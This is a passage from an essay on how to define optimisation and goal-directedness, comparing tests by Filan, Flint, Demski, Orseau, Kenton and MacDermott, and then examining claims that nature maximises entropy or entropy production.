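One commenter tried to save the definition by saying that the cap and the liver are both "downstream" from a real optimiser, the bottler for the cap and evolution for the liver. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the crust.

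Filan later found a counterexample in the opposite direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go, thinking hard about each move and playing well. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or dies. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is obviously not trying to lose. So raising a quantity above what it would otherwise have been is neither sufficient nor necessary for optimising it. Yudkowsky's formula handles the Go player correctly, because it compares the win with a random result and not with what Shin would have done.

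Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internals, so that you could tell whether a program was an optimiser by reading it, before running it. Reviewing his essay later, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one. A commenter suggested looking at how a system behaves in a range of situations instead. An ordinary bottle cap and a superintelligent one with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle, would both stay on in a cupboard, but only the superintelligent one would stay on when you tried to unscrew it.

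### Basins and targets

Alex Flint, who also writes about AI alignment, built a definition on this idea in 2020. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds √2 by making (*x*² − 2)² as small as it can. It starts with a guess of 1, works out the slope at that point and moves the guess a little way downhill. If each move is a twentieth of the slope, the guesses run 1, 1.2, 1.33, 1.39, 1.41. If you overwrite the guess with 1.8 while the program is running, the next one will be 1.35, and the program will climb back to 1.41 from there. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you did this to them. (Even this one has its limits. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, and a guess of 0 stays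 where it is because the slope there is zero.)

Flint looks at whole systems and doesn't try to separate the optimiser from what it optimises. A capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because the water merely stays inside, and a molecule placed outside won't return. A person trying to make money does form an optimising system together with the surrounding economy. But Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the person's liver is the part doing the optimising, just as it would be a mistake to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

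He grades optimising systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how far the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it just as robust.

A ball in a valley behaves like the marble in its bowl, so it qualifies as an optimising system. But it is robust only to changes in its position and speed. A cube in its place will stop short of the bottom, and so will a ball blocked by a barrier across the slope. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over the barrier, and a good enough robot will deal with many other obstacles that gravity can't. But adding the robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, because cutting a wire or changing one bit of memory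 may disable the robot. Reversing a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint sees a continuous range between the bare valley and the valley with the robot.

He also considers the universe as it moves towards maximum entropy. Nearly all possible configurations of its matter are at or close to the maximum, so the target is almost as large as the basin. He concludes that the universe is not an optimising system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

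Critics soon asked whether a metal bar that is hot at one end would count as an optimiser. Only a few of the possible temperature patterns along the bar are uniform, and the bar reaches one of them from almost any start. So the second law of thermodynamics seems to make every closed object an optimiser. Another critic argued that nothing would qualify, not even a mushroom growing in a sealed jar. Entropy rises in a closed system, so the states it ends up among are never fewer than the states it might have started from.

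These objections contradict each other because the critics are counting different things. If a bar is made of three blocks that share 12 units of energy, there are 91 ways to divide the units between the blocks, and only one gives each block four. By this count, a bar that evens out has reached a one-in-91 outcome, which is worth 6.5 bits. But each of those divisions covers a vast number of ways of sharing the energy among the atoms, and the even division covers the most. In a real bar, nearly all the ways of sharing the energy among the atoms produce divisions that a thermometer can't distinguish from even, so counting atom by atom gives the same bar almost zero bits.

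Flint judges the universe by counting configurations atom by atom, but for the ball he counts only positions and leaves out the heat it gives to the valley as it settles. If he included the heat, the ball's resting place would also contain nearly all the configurations. So the size of the target can't distinguish the ball from the universe unless we have a reason to describe them differently. One commenter pointed out a way to exploit this, which is to enlarge the basin as much as you like by adding dummy variables that the system always resets to zero.

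Robustness is a better guide. Neither the gas nor the bar would do anything about an obstacle, such as a partition in the gas or a layer of insulation halfway along the bar, but the robot would remove the insulation if that were its job. This comparison doesn't depend on how we count the states.

Flint's definition also misses some things that most people would call optimisers. A program might use algebra to find the lowest point of a curve in one step, without passing through worse guesses. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target state, because at any speed they would like to go faster.

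### Pouring cold water on a problem

The idea of retargetability had come up years earlier on LessWrong, when Tyler claimed that water flowing downhill is an optimisation process and that the quantity it optimises is entropy. One commenter objected that a nation whose GDP rises every year isn't necessarily optimising its GDP. Another conceded that flowing water has something like an objective function and makes steady progress towards it, but said that it lacks retargetability. If you change the environment, natural selection will take a population in a new direction by the same mechanism, and if you train a rational agent to have different tastes, it will make different choices. But the commenter found it hard to imagine giving water a different "downhill". The same commenter allowed that iron balls rolling on a table with movable magnets underneath might count as optimising.

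Tyler answered that water can settle at the low point of any function of one or two variables if you shape the ground to match. He couldn't think of an optimisation problem where you couldn't easily use water this way. He also asked for a reference, since the usual definitions of optimisation don't include retargeting.

Tyler has a point about the water, and the commenter's own example supports him. Changing the environment to retarget natural selection reshapes the landscape that the population moves through, just as Tyler proposed to reshape the ground. If changing the environment counts as retargeting, then so does changing the ground. The cases differ in how large a change you need. You may have to move tonnes of earth to make water collect somewhere new, but you can retarget a thermostat by turning a dial.

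Being easy to retarget doesn't show that a system is directed at anything. A farmer can use a light sluice gate to send a stream into either of two fields, but the water won't reach the field she chose if a fallen tree blocks its way. A system can also be directed at an end and still be hard to retarget. Flint calls a tree an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once.

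Retargetability is more useful as a clue to where a system keeps its target. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that you can retarget a thermostat by turning up the dial or by tampering with its sensor so that it reads too low. Either way, the heating will work towards a warmer room and compensate for an open window just as before. The marble in the bowl has no part that can be adjusted like this to give it a new target.

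### Selection and control

Filan credits the bottle cap example to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski argues that people use the word "optimiser" for two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option, find out how good it is and then try another, and only its final choice matters. The standard example is a search algorithm that tests one setting after another and then reports the best. A control process has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, so every turn counts.

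We can measure a search algorithm's optimisation power by comparing its answer with a random one, because the list of options and the objective function are both given. For a guided missile, we have to imagine the paths it might have flown and decide what an unguided missile would have done. The guided missile's target may not be written down anywhere inside it either. Demski thinks this makes measuring control much more subjective.

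The distinction also helps to explain what drift lacks. Ten molecules in a box pass through one arrangement after another, a little like a search, but nothing picks out an even split and keeps it. A marble follows a single path, as a missile does, but nothing compares its course with a target.

Demski ranks control processes in a rough order, with the bottle cap at the bottom because it has no real sensors and nothing to act with. A thermostat senses and corrects. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat whose target isn't written down in any one place. Guided missiles may use a simple model of the world, and a chess program controls a game by searching through imagined versions of it. Demski wrote the essay partly in response to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicit objective.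 The chess program meets that definition but the plant doesn't, even though the plant achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. Demski thinks things start to resemble agents well before they begin to search.

He admits that the line between selection and control is blurred. He considers defining selection by its perfect feedback, but many search algorithms have to work with poor feedback. He also considers defining it as a process in which only the final result matters, but natural selection, which is clearly a selection process, has no final result. By the end he suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and says he is probably still somewhat confused.

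### Agents and devices

Several later tests start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought the stance is justified when it helps us to predict.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They write down two families of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device is a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, with some chance of a mistake. If both families are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

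P(agent | behaviour) = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability that the agent family gives to the observed behaviour, averaged over possible goals, and *D* is the same for devices. In the most general version, each explanation starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down.

A falling stone is a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it's cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near this temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, has a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. Described as a device, the network is an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but the goal of winning at Go is a short description that predicts a lot of what it does.

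The method was tested on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one. The odds favoured an agent even more strongly, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away. The route was clumsy, but the balloon was so hard to reach that no simple reflex would have got there.

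The result depends heavily on which explanations are on the list. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another. When the list included agents that sometimes change their goals, the method gave a probability close to 1 that the triangle was an agent. With only agents that never change their goals on the list, the device explanation scored better. A high probability for one family of explanations may also mean only that the other family is worse. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, although both families had predicted its moves slightly worse than giving each direction a probability of one quarter would have done.

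Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, and a 2025 paper that cites their work is titled *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Yudkowsky similarly said that a powerful enough mind could predict people like the moving parts of a machine, without mentioning what they want. Filan finds this unsatisfactory because a definition based on what we can't predict mechanically stops working once we have the source code. He says he can understand a search algorithm completely and still see that it is optimising.

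Filan is right if "optimising" means what "directed at" has meant so far. How much an observer knows affects which description is convenient, but not whether the triangle would go round a new wall to reach the balloon.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper uses roughly this condition to define agents.

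This test is stricter than it sounds. A forum post also called *Discovering Agents* describes a heater rewired so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The post says the same about most AI systems that learn by trial and error. After training, the system's way of choosing actions is fixed and usually won't adapt if the effects of those actions change, whereas the training process would have produced a different system if it had taken place under the changed conditions.

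The thermostat did well in the earlier tests because they changed only the room, for instance by opening a window, and not the heater. A tree is probably in the same position. If a shoot bending towards a lamp pulled a cord that drew a curtain across the light, nothing we know about shoots suggests that it would learn to stop. The woman saving for a flat, by contrast, would move her money if her bank began charging more on deposits than it paid in interest.

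A system can therefore be directed at a quantity under some changes and not others, so it helps to specify which. The thermostat will hold the room's temperature if someone opens the windows, but not if someone tampers with the wiring.

To apply the test formally, you need a diagram in which some variables stand for events, such as which way a mouse runs, and others for the rules that govern those events. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that nobody has defined which variables count as rules. You can draw the same situation with or without them, and the test finds an agent in one drawing of a mouse but not in the other. They also object that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer, while Dennett's idea allows for degrees.

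### Scoring a mouse

Their own measure asks how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a goal than by guessing at random. They imagine an agent that picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp(*β* × expected utility of the action)

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the standard of the supposed goal, and *β* is how reliably the agent chooses well. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it settles on the best action. You choose the *β* that best fits what the system really does. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is then

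average of log(probability given to the action taken) − log(1/*n*)

A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese either to its left or to its right. If it runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting model of it as an agent does the same, and the average log-probability that model gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the measure is high for any strong connection between the choice and the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that you could give the mouse that runs away a negative score instead.

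"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that a system scores zero for goal-directedness towards any goal it can't affect. The paper also reports an experiment on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, in which the goal was made easier by enlarging the area that counted as success. The system's score for that goal fell, even though it still behaved perfectly. When most ways of behaving would succeed, success is poor evidence that a system is optimising. For the same reason, a gas spreading out is poor evidence that the gas is optimising anything.

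But the measure doesn't exclude the marble. Suppose we release a marble to the left or right of the centre of a bowl, treat the direction it rolls as its choice, and treat reaching the bottom as its goal. The marble always rolls towards the bottom, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The measure compares the marble only with random guessing, so the score doesn't reflect that gravity explains the motion just as well. Orseau's method would take this into account, because it includes devices among the possible explanations.

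The score also depends on which variables you examine. If you leave out the one a system is optimising, the system may look aimless. And since the score reflects only the situations the system actually encounters, two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a different first move leads one of them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying the measure to deliberately altered situations, in the spirit of Kenton's test, might separate true goals from accidental ones. That would help with the marble, because if you cut a hole in the side of the bowl, the marble will roll into it as often as you put it back, whereas a mouse that kept falling through the floor on its way to the cheese would soon try another route.

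The table applies the tests to six cases. Where the inventor of a test never discussed a case, the entry follows from the definition.

| Test | Gas spreading out | Marble in a bowl | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Tree | Woman saving for a flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimisation power, with no simpler account available | Almost no bits | Some bits, but a simpler account exists | Some bits, but a simpler account exists | Borderline | Passes | Passes |
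| Flint's optimising system | Extremely weak at most | Yes, but weak | No | Yes | Yes, and robust | Yes, and robust |
| Retargetable by a small change | No | No | No | Yes, by its dial | With difficulty | Yes |
| Demski's selection or control | Neither | Neither | Neither | Control | Control | Control, with selection inside |
| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device | Device | Device | Device | On a knife edge | Depends on the observer | Agent |
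| Kenton and colleagues: adapts if its actions have new effects | No | No | Only with its designers | Only with its designers | Probably not by itself | Yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues: goal-directedness score | Near zero | High | Zero, as it has no options | High | High for light | High |

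## Does nature maximise entropy?

A gas spreading through a box did badly on almost every test of optimisation, yet physicists routinely write that its entropy goes to a maximum. Someone who says that nature maximises entropy may mean the second law of thermodynamics, the maximum entropy method, or the maximum entropy production principle. The second law is about as secure as anything in physics. The maximum entropy method, which the American physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957, is advice on how to make predictions from incomplete information. Physicists still dispute the maximum entropy production principle, which Tyler had in mind when he wrote that civilisation maximises entropy. The success of one of these doesn't count as evidence for another.

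### A hundred balls in two urns

In 1907 the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest described a toy model that shows how the second law works. Two urns hold 100 numbered balls, 70 in the left urn and 30 in the right. At each move, someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random and moves that ball to the other urn. Since 70 of the balls are on the left, the first move has a 0.7 probability of bringing the urns closer to an even split. On average, one move takes the left urn from 70 balls to 69.6, and after 100 moves the average is about 53.

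Every ball is equally likely to move, whichever urn it is in and however many balls each urn holds, so no move is chosen to produce an even split. If the urns do reach 50 and 50, the next move always changes the split to 51 and 49.

What favours the even split is the number of ways to make one. You can choose 70 balls for the left urn in about 2.9 × 10²⁵ ways and 50 balls in about 1.0 × 10²⁹ ways, which is some 3,400 times as many. In the long run the balls spend equal time in every arrangement, so they spend most of it near an even split. Boltzmann's formula turns the count into an entropy:

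*S* = *k* ln *W*

Here *W* is the number of arrangements, and *k* is a very small constant.

Entropy only tends to rise, and it sometimes falls. The left urn will return to exactly 70 balls about once every 43,000 moves on average. It will eventually hold all 100, but at a million moves a second, the average wait is about three million times the age of the universe.

To see whether the urns are directed at an even split, change the rule. Suppose that whenever you draw a ball from the left urn, you toss a coin and put it back if the coin lands heads. The left urn will now settle at about two-thirds of the balls. There are still far more ways to split them evenly, but nothing in the urns compensates for the coin. (In real matter, a bias like this usually comes from a difference in energy, and the heat given off raises the entropy of the surroundings by more than the uneven split lowers it.)

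In *The second law, maximum entropy production and Liouville's theorem*, Dewar and Maritan (2011) set out a short proof by Jaynes that extends the counting to any isolated system. Suppose that whenever you prepare a system in state A, you later find it in state B. The laws of motion never merge two microscopic histories into one, so the *W*(A) arrangements you might have started from lead to equally many different arrangements, all of which must belong to B. Therefore *W*(B) is at least as large as *W*(A), and the entropy can't have fallen.

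The reverse change is possible, but the system would have to start in the small part of B that leads back to A. The chance of this is about *W*(A)/*W*(B). A result called the fluctuation theorem expresses the same idea for a process that produces entropy at an average rate *σ* over a time *τ*:

probability of −*σ* ÷ probability of *σ* = exp(−*τσ*/*k*)

If a process produces entropy of 10*k*, its reverse is about 22,000 times less likely, and such reversals are common enough to observe in microscopic systems. When a millionth of a joule of heat passes from a body at 300 kelvin to one at 299, it produces about 800 billion *k*. The reverse is less likely by a factor of about *e* to the power of 800 billion, so nobody has ever seen a cup of tea warm up by taking heat from cooler air.

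None of this involves overcoming an obstacle. It is also why Flint judged the universe at most an extremely weak optimising system.

### What the physicist maximises

Suppose all you know about a die is that it has averaged 4.5 over a great many throws, when a fair one would average 3.5. Countless sets of probabilities fit this. Jaynes's advice is to choose the set with the largest value of

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

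where *p* is the probability of each face and *H* measures how much information you lack. This gives a six a probability of about 35 per cent, a five 24, a four 17, a three 11, a two 8 and a one 5. Any other choice that fits the average would build in something you don't know.

In this example you, not the die, maximise an entropy. If the die turns out to show only fours and fives, in equal numbers, its true probabilities have a much lower *H* than your estimate. This breaks no law, but it shows that your estimate left out a constraint. *Maximum Caliber Inference and the Stochastic Ising Model* (2016) describes the method as "merely an algorithm, a messenger". According to *Predictive statistical mechanics and macroscopic time evolution* (2015), Jaynes himself was clear that it is a form of statistical inference, not a physical theory that explains behaviour from first principles.

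The confusion arises because the method works so well on gases. If you know only a gas's average energy, maximising *H* gives the same probabilities physicists had already obtained by counting arrangements. *Statistical mechanics unifies different ecological patterns* gives Jaynes's explanation for this match, which is that if the same conditions produce the same large-scale behaviour every time, those conditions must be enough to predict it, and you can safely ignore everything else. The method works because the behaviour is reproducible, and it would work just as well if the molecules had no tendency towards anything in particular.

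*Probability as a physical motive* proposes that we recognise probability "not as ignorance, and not as dice, but as a physical motive". Probability already describes how the urns behave, though, and calling it a "motive" adds nothing to the figure of 0.7. The word also wrongly suggests that the balls would resist the coin.

### As fast as possible

Under the maximum entropy production principle, a system with an outside source of energy produces entropy as fast as its constraints allow, whereas the second law doesn't specify how fast entropy increases.

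*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) traces one version of the idea that nature maximises entropy to Alfred Lotka. In 1922 Lotka argued that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more of the available energy than their competitors. Living things eventually turn nearly all the energy they capture into heat, so capturing more generally means producing more entropy. But Lotka's idea concerns *useful* energy. An animal that caught twice as much food and let half of it rot would produce at least as much entropy as one that ate it all, but it would leave fewer young.

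Another version began with Willem Malkus and George Veronis, who suggested that a fluid heated from below adopts whichever possible pattern of circulation carries the most heat. In *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics*, Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025) generalise this to any system far enough from equilibrium. They argue that, of the possible structures, the one that produces the most entropy becomes stable, and they use this to explain the origin and early evolution of life.

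The most impressive evidence comes from the climate. In the 1970s the atmospheric physicist Garth Paltridge calculated the temperatures of the Earth's zones without modelling the winds. He assumed instead that the atmosphere carries heat towards the poles at whatever rate produces the most entropy, and the temperatures he got were roughly right. Other researchers later did similar calculations for Mars and for Titan, Saturn's largest moon.

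A simplified planet shows how this works. Suppose it has a warm zone and a cold zone, and that sunlight alone would keep one 80 degrees hotter than the other. Measure heat in units such that each unit the winds carry across narrows the gap by one degree. If they carry *F* units, the gap is 80 − *F*, and the entropy they produce is roughly proportional to the heat moved times the gap:

*F* × (80 − *F*)

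Still air produces no entropy, because no heat moves. Winds strong enough to eliminate the temperature difference also produce none, because heat moving between equal temperatures creates no entropy. Entropy production is highest at *F* = 40, where the winds have halved the temperature difference.

It is remarkable that such a crude calculation is even roughly accurate. But its result doesn't depend on how thick the atmosphere is or how fast the planet spins. It would give the same answer for a world with hardly any air, which can't be right. Fixing this means adding the thinness of the air as a further constraint, and then one has to know which constraints to add.

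The prediction also depends on which entropy production is maximised. Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, points out that Paltridge maximised only the part that comes from moving heat through the atmosphere, not the planet's total. Bruers illustrates the difference with three sites in a row, where we know how well the first link conducts but not the second. Near equilibrium, maximising the entropy production of the unknown link predicts that it conducts exactly as well as the known one, while maximising the total predicts that it conducts infinitely well. Bruers concludes that people use one name for several different principles.

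Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, defend a narrower version due to the engineer Hans Ziegler. In this version, given the forces acting at one place, such as a temperature gradient, the flows there are the ones that produce the most entropy among those for which entropy production equals the sum of each force times its flow. The principle yields familiar laws such as Ohm's and Fourier's. It fixes only the local relation between force and flow, so it doesn't constrain the entropy production of a whole system over time. Martyushev and Seleznev suspect that Paltridge succeeded because this relation is nearly linear in the climate, in which case maximising locally and globally may be equivalent.

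They also restrict the principle to "complex" systems, whose parts influence each other. This excludes the simple chains of chemical reactions that critics have used as counterexamples. Ziegler had stated the restriction long before, so it is not just an excuse. But it makes the principle harder to test, because the excluded systems are the ones where we can most easily calculate the right answer and check the principle against it.

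### Dewar's derivations

For a long time the principle had some successes and no accepted explanation. In 2003 Roderick Dewar tried to supply one by applying Jaynes's method to whole microscopic histories, or paths, and not just to arrangements at one moment. Dewar, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, fixes the average energy and mass at each point at the start, together with the average flows across the boundary, and chooses the path probabilities that maximise −Σ *p* ln *p*. Apart from a term for the end points, the probability of a path then comes out proportional to

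exp(*τσ*/2*k*)

where *σ* is the rate at which that path produces entropy. Running a path backwards changes the sign of *σ*, so a path and its reverse differ in probability by a factor of exp(*τσ*/*k*), which is the fluctuation theorem.

To reach maximum entropy production, Dewar then let the initial densities and the flows vary, because they are not really known in advance. He looked for the steady state that the largest number of paths could realise, and argued that this state has the greatest entropy production.

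Bruers checked the argument on a model simple enough to solve exactly. Near equilibrium, the logarithm of the number of paths was a constant *minus* *τσ*/2. More entropy production meant fewer paths, so the same reasoning led to a principle of minimum entropy production. Dewar published another derivation in 2005, and Bruers found that its main argument holds only near equilibrium. Dewar uses an approximation that is good for flows close to their average, and applies it to both a flow and its exact reverse. Both can be close to the average only if the average is close to zero.

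Paquette (2017), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, objected to the path probabilities from which Dewar starts. Dewar's constraints make any two paths equally likely if they begin in the same state and have the same average flows. For example, a speck of dust in water may start at rest, pick up speed and come to rest again. Its net change in energy is zero whether it moved gently or violently in between, so Dewar's formula gives both histories the same probability. Using the standard equation for the speck's motion, Paquette showed that the probability falls exponentially with the square of the swing in speed. This is the most damaging of the criticisms, because everything else in both papers depends on the path probabilities.

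Dewar and Maritan accepted that critics had "rightly criticised" the earlier arguments on technical grounds. They offered a new argument, which they call heuristic, based on counting the histories of the *environment* in which a given steady state could exist. For a state that produces entropy at rate *σ* over a period *τ*, the number is exp(*τσ*/*k*), so if one state produces 10*k* more entropy than another over the same period, it can exist in about 22,000 times as many environments. If we know nothing about the environment, we should expect to find the state that produces more entropy.

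The argument is weak where it moves from the number of environments to what happens in one of them. A metal rod with one end in boiling water and the other in ice has a single steady state, which its conductivity determines. The rod would produce more entropy if it conducted better, and there may be more environments in which a better conductor could sit, but that doesn't make this rod conduct better. We can use the count to infer what to expect when several steady states are open to a system and we don't know which it is in.

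Dewar had already moved in this direction in 2009, when he recast maximum entropy production as an inference algorithm that translates physical assumptions into predictions. On this view, if the predicted climate is wrong, the modeller has left out a constraint, as with the die that showed only fours and fives. This makes the principle safe from refutation, but it is then no longer a claim about what nature does. Martyushev and Seleznev reject this view. They say one could refute the principle by examining a complex system at the point where it switches from one pattern to another, and finding that it most often switched to the pattern with the least entropy production.

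### Hopping between states

Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, tested the rival principles on systems where they could compute everything. Each system hops at random among a list of states, as a molecule changes shape or an atom in a laser changes its energy level, and the chance of each hop depends only on the present state. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of being in state *s* and *R*(*s*→*s*′) is the rate of hopping from *s* to *s*′, the system produces entropy, in units of *k*, at the rate

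*σ* = Σ *p*(*s*) *R*(*s*→*s*′) ln [*p*(*s*) *R*(*s*→*s*′) ÷ *p*(*s*′) *R*(*s*′→*s*)]

where the sum covers every possible hop.

The urns are a simple case. Suppose each ball hops to the other urn once a second on average, and a fraction *x* of them are on the left. The formula then gives a rate of (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) per ball. This is 0 at an even split, 0.34 at 70 to 30 and 4.5 at 99 to 1, and it grows without limit as the right urn empties. In any such network, the rate is infinite for an instant if a state is empty while hops into it are still possible. This can't happen in a steady state, where as much probability flows into each state as out of it, so a steady state never has the maximum rate.

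The proof is correct, but it refutes only one version of the principle. It compares a steady state with momentary distributions, whereas Sawada and colleagues are concerned with a choice between several lasting states. Ray and Boyd acknowledge that definitions differ, and they report conflicting findings on systems with several long-lived states. Robert Endres found that the state with the highest entropy production was statistically favoured, while Gianmaria Falasco and Massimiliano Esposito found that those with the lowest were the most stable. Di Vita (2014), in *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions*, argued that in a broad class of systems, including many that oscillate, a steady state can be stable only if it minimises entropy production.

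Ray and Boyd show that steady states don't always minimise entropy production either. A steady state does so only if every state contributes to entropy production at the same rate. They checked this with a system that cycles through three states, with an outside pump driving one of the steps. The steady state minimised entropy production at only two settings of the pump, one where the cycle was in equilibrium and another where all three steps were identical.

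They then generated large random networks, with up to 729 states in the main comparison and a direct link between every pair. The steady state came surprisingly close to the minimum, typically within several per cent, while distributions chosen at random produced about twice the minimum. The result held when they removed nine in ten links, provided that the number of links per state still grew with the network. When each state had only about four links regardless of the network's size, the gap widened by orders of magnitude as they added states. They acknowledge that these results depend on how they sampled the networks.

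A dense network can have close to the minimum entropy production without any tendency to minimise it. In one counterexample, every hop into or out of one state of a dense 1,000-state network was slowed down, so the system could stay in that state and produce almost no entropy. The distribution with the minimum entropy production moved almost entirely into that state, but the real steady state hardly changed, and its excess entropy production over the minimum grew without limit. The original network had been near the minimum because its links were numerous and similar, and it did not stay there once some links were much slower than the rest.

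### Silver in two vials

Han and colleagues have produced what looks like direct evidence of competition to produce entropy. They suspended silver flakes in a vial of alcohol and applied a voltage between two electrodes in the liquid. The electric field pulls the flakes into a chain, and the current jumps once the chain joins the electrodes. They then wired two such vials in parallel, so that both had the same voltage, and used one resistor to limit the total current. In an 80-volt run, a chain formed in one vial after about 20 seconds, and the current in the other fell almost to zero and stayed there.

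This happened in 14 of the 15 paired runs that Han and colleagues list. In the other, at 300 volts, both vials formed chains and shared the current, with 54 per cent of the possible maximum in one and 44 per cent in the other. In another experiment, the chain in the winning vial broke and the other vial took over. On average, the final current was 97.6 per cent of the maximum that the resistor allowed. Han and colleagues see these results as support for a law under which nature selects the path that produces entropy fastest, and suggest that natural selection is a special case.

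The experimenters chose a circuit so that they could calculate the maximum beforehand instead of fitting the constraints to the result. The precaution is sensible but doesn't achieve much. With a source voltage *V* and a series resistor *R*, the maximum rate of heating is *V*²/*R*, which the circuit would reach if the vials had no resistance. A copper wire between the terminals would come closer to this maximum than the silver did. So the figure of 97.6 per cent mostly shows that a chain of silver conducts much better than a resistor of half a million ohms.

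Han and colleagues also explain the competition without a new law. A chain lowers the resistance of its vial, so more of the voltage falls across the resistor and less across both vials. At 97.6 per cent of the maximum current, an 80-volt source leaves only about 2 volts for the vials. In their single-vial experiments, flakes needed at least 40 volts to form a chain. Ohm's law is therefore enough to predict that the losing vial will have too little voltage to form one.

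The experiment also illustrates Bruers's point about which system's entropy one counts. The heat produced inside a vial is greatest when its resistance equals that of the resistor, and the heat in the whole circuit is greatest when the vial's resistance is zero. As the flakes linked up, the heat inside the winning vial rose, peaked and fell, while the heat in the whole circuit kept rising. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any such principle must specify which entropy it refers to. They also accept that two working chains would be expected to produce more entropy in total than one, so they take the law to be about selecting a path at each moment rather than reaching the best final state.

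Changing the power supply would help to separate a general law from this circuit's feedback. Suppose it held the current fixed instead of the voltage. The heat produced would then be the current squared times the resistance, so a chain that cut the whole circuit's resistance to a tenth would also cut the heat to a tenth. With a fixed voltage, the same chain would multiply the heat by ten. The field would presumably still pull the flakes together, because they respond to the field and not to the heat produced. If so, the same chain would maximise entropy production on one power supply and reduce it on another. The experiment would then demonstrate well how feedback can produce a single winner, but it would give poor support to the paper's further suggestion that thermodynamics is driving civilisation to harness the energy of whole stars.

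### One function, two extremes

What an outside source holds fixed matters well beyond silver. Flachberger and Einkemmer (2026), in *Variational principles for dissipative continua*, use it to reconcile two old families of principles, one of maximum and one of minimum dissipation. Dissipation, *P*, is the rate at which a process turns usable energy into heat, and at a constant temperature it is proportional to entropy production. Let *Ḟ* be the rate of change of the system's stored free energy, the energy that could do work. It is negative while the store is running down. The function that connects the two families is the Rayleighian, named after Lord Rayleigh:

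*ℛ* = *Ḟ* + ½*P*

In these systems, near enough to equilibrium for flows to be proportional to forces, the actual rates are those that minimise *ℛ*. When a closed system relaxes at constant temperature, everything the store releases becomes heat, so *Ḟ* = −*P* and *ℛ* = −½*P*. The smallest *ℛ* then goes with the *largest* dissipation. When an outside motor maintains a steady state by fixing the speed of some part, the store neither fills nor empties, so *Ḟ* = 0 and *ℛ* = ½*P*, and the smallest *ℛ* goes with the *smallest* dissipation.

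Their example has two processes running at rates *a* and *b*, with

*Ḟ* = −2*a* − 3*b*
*P* = 3*a*² + 3*ab* + 2*b*²

*ℛ* is smallest where its slope in each direction is zero, so 3*a* + 1.5*b* = 2 and 1.5*a* + 2*b* = 3. Solving these gives *a* = −2/15 and *b* = 8/5. The table compares these rates with some others at which the heat produced also equals the energy released.

| *a* | *b* | Energy released (2*a* + 3*b*) | Dissipation *P* | *ℛ* |
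|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 5/8 | 5/8 | 3.13 | 3.13 | −1.56 |
| 0 | 3/2 | 4.50 | 4.50 | −2.25 |
| −2/15 | 8/5 | 4.53 | 4.53 | −2.27 |

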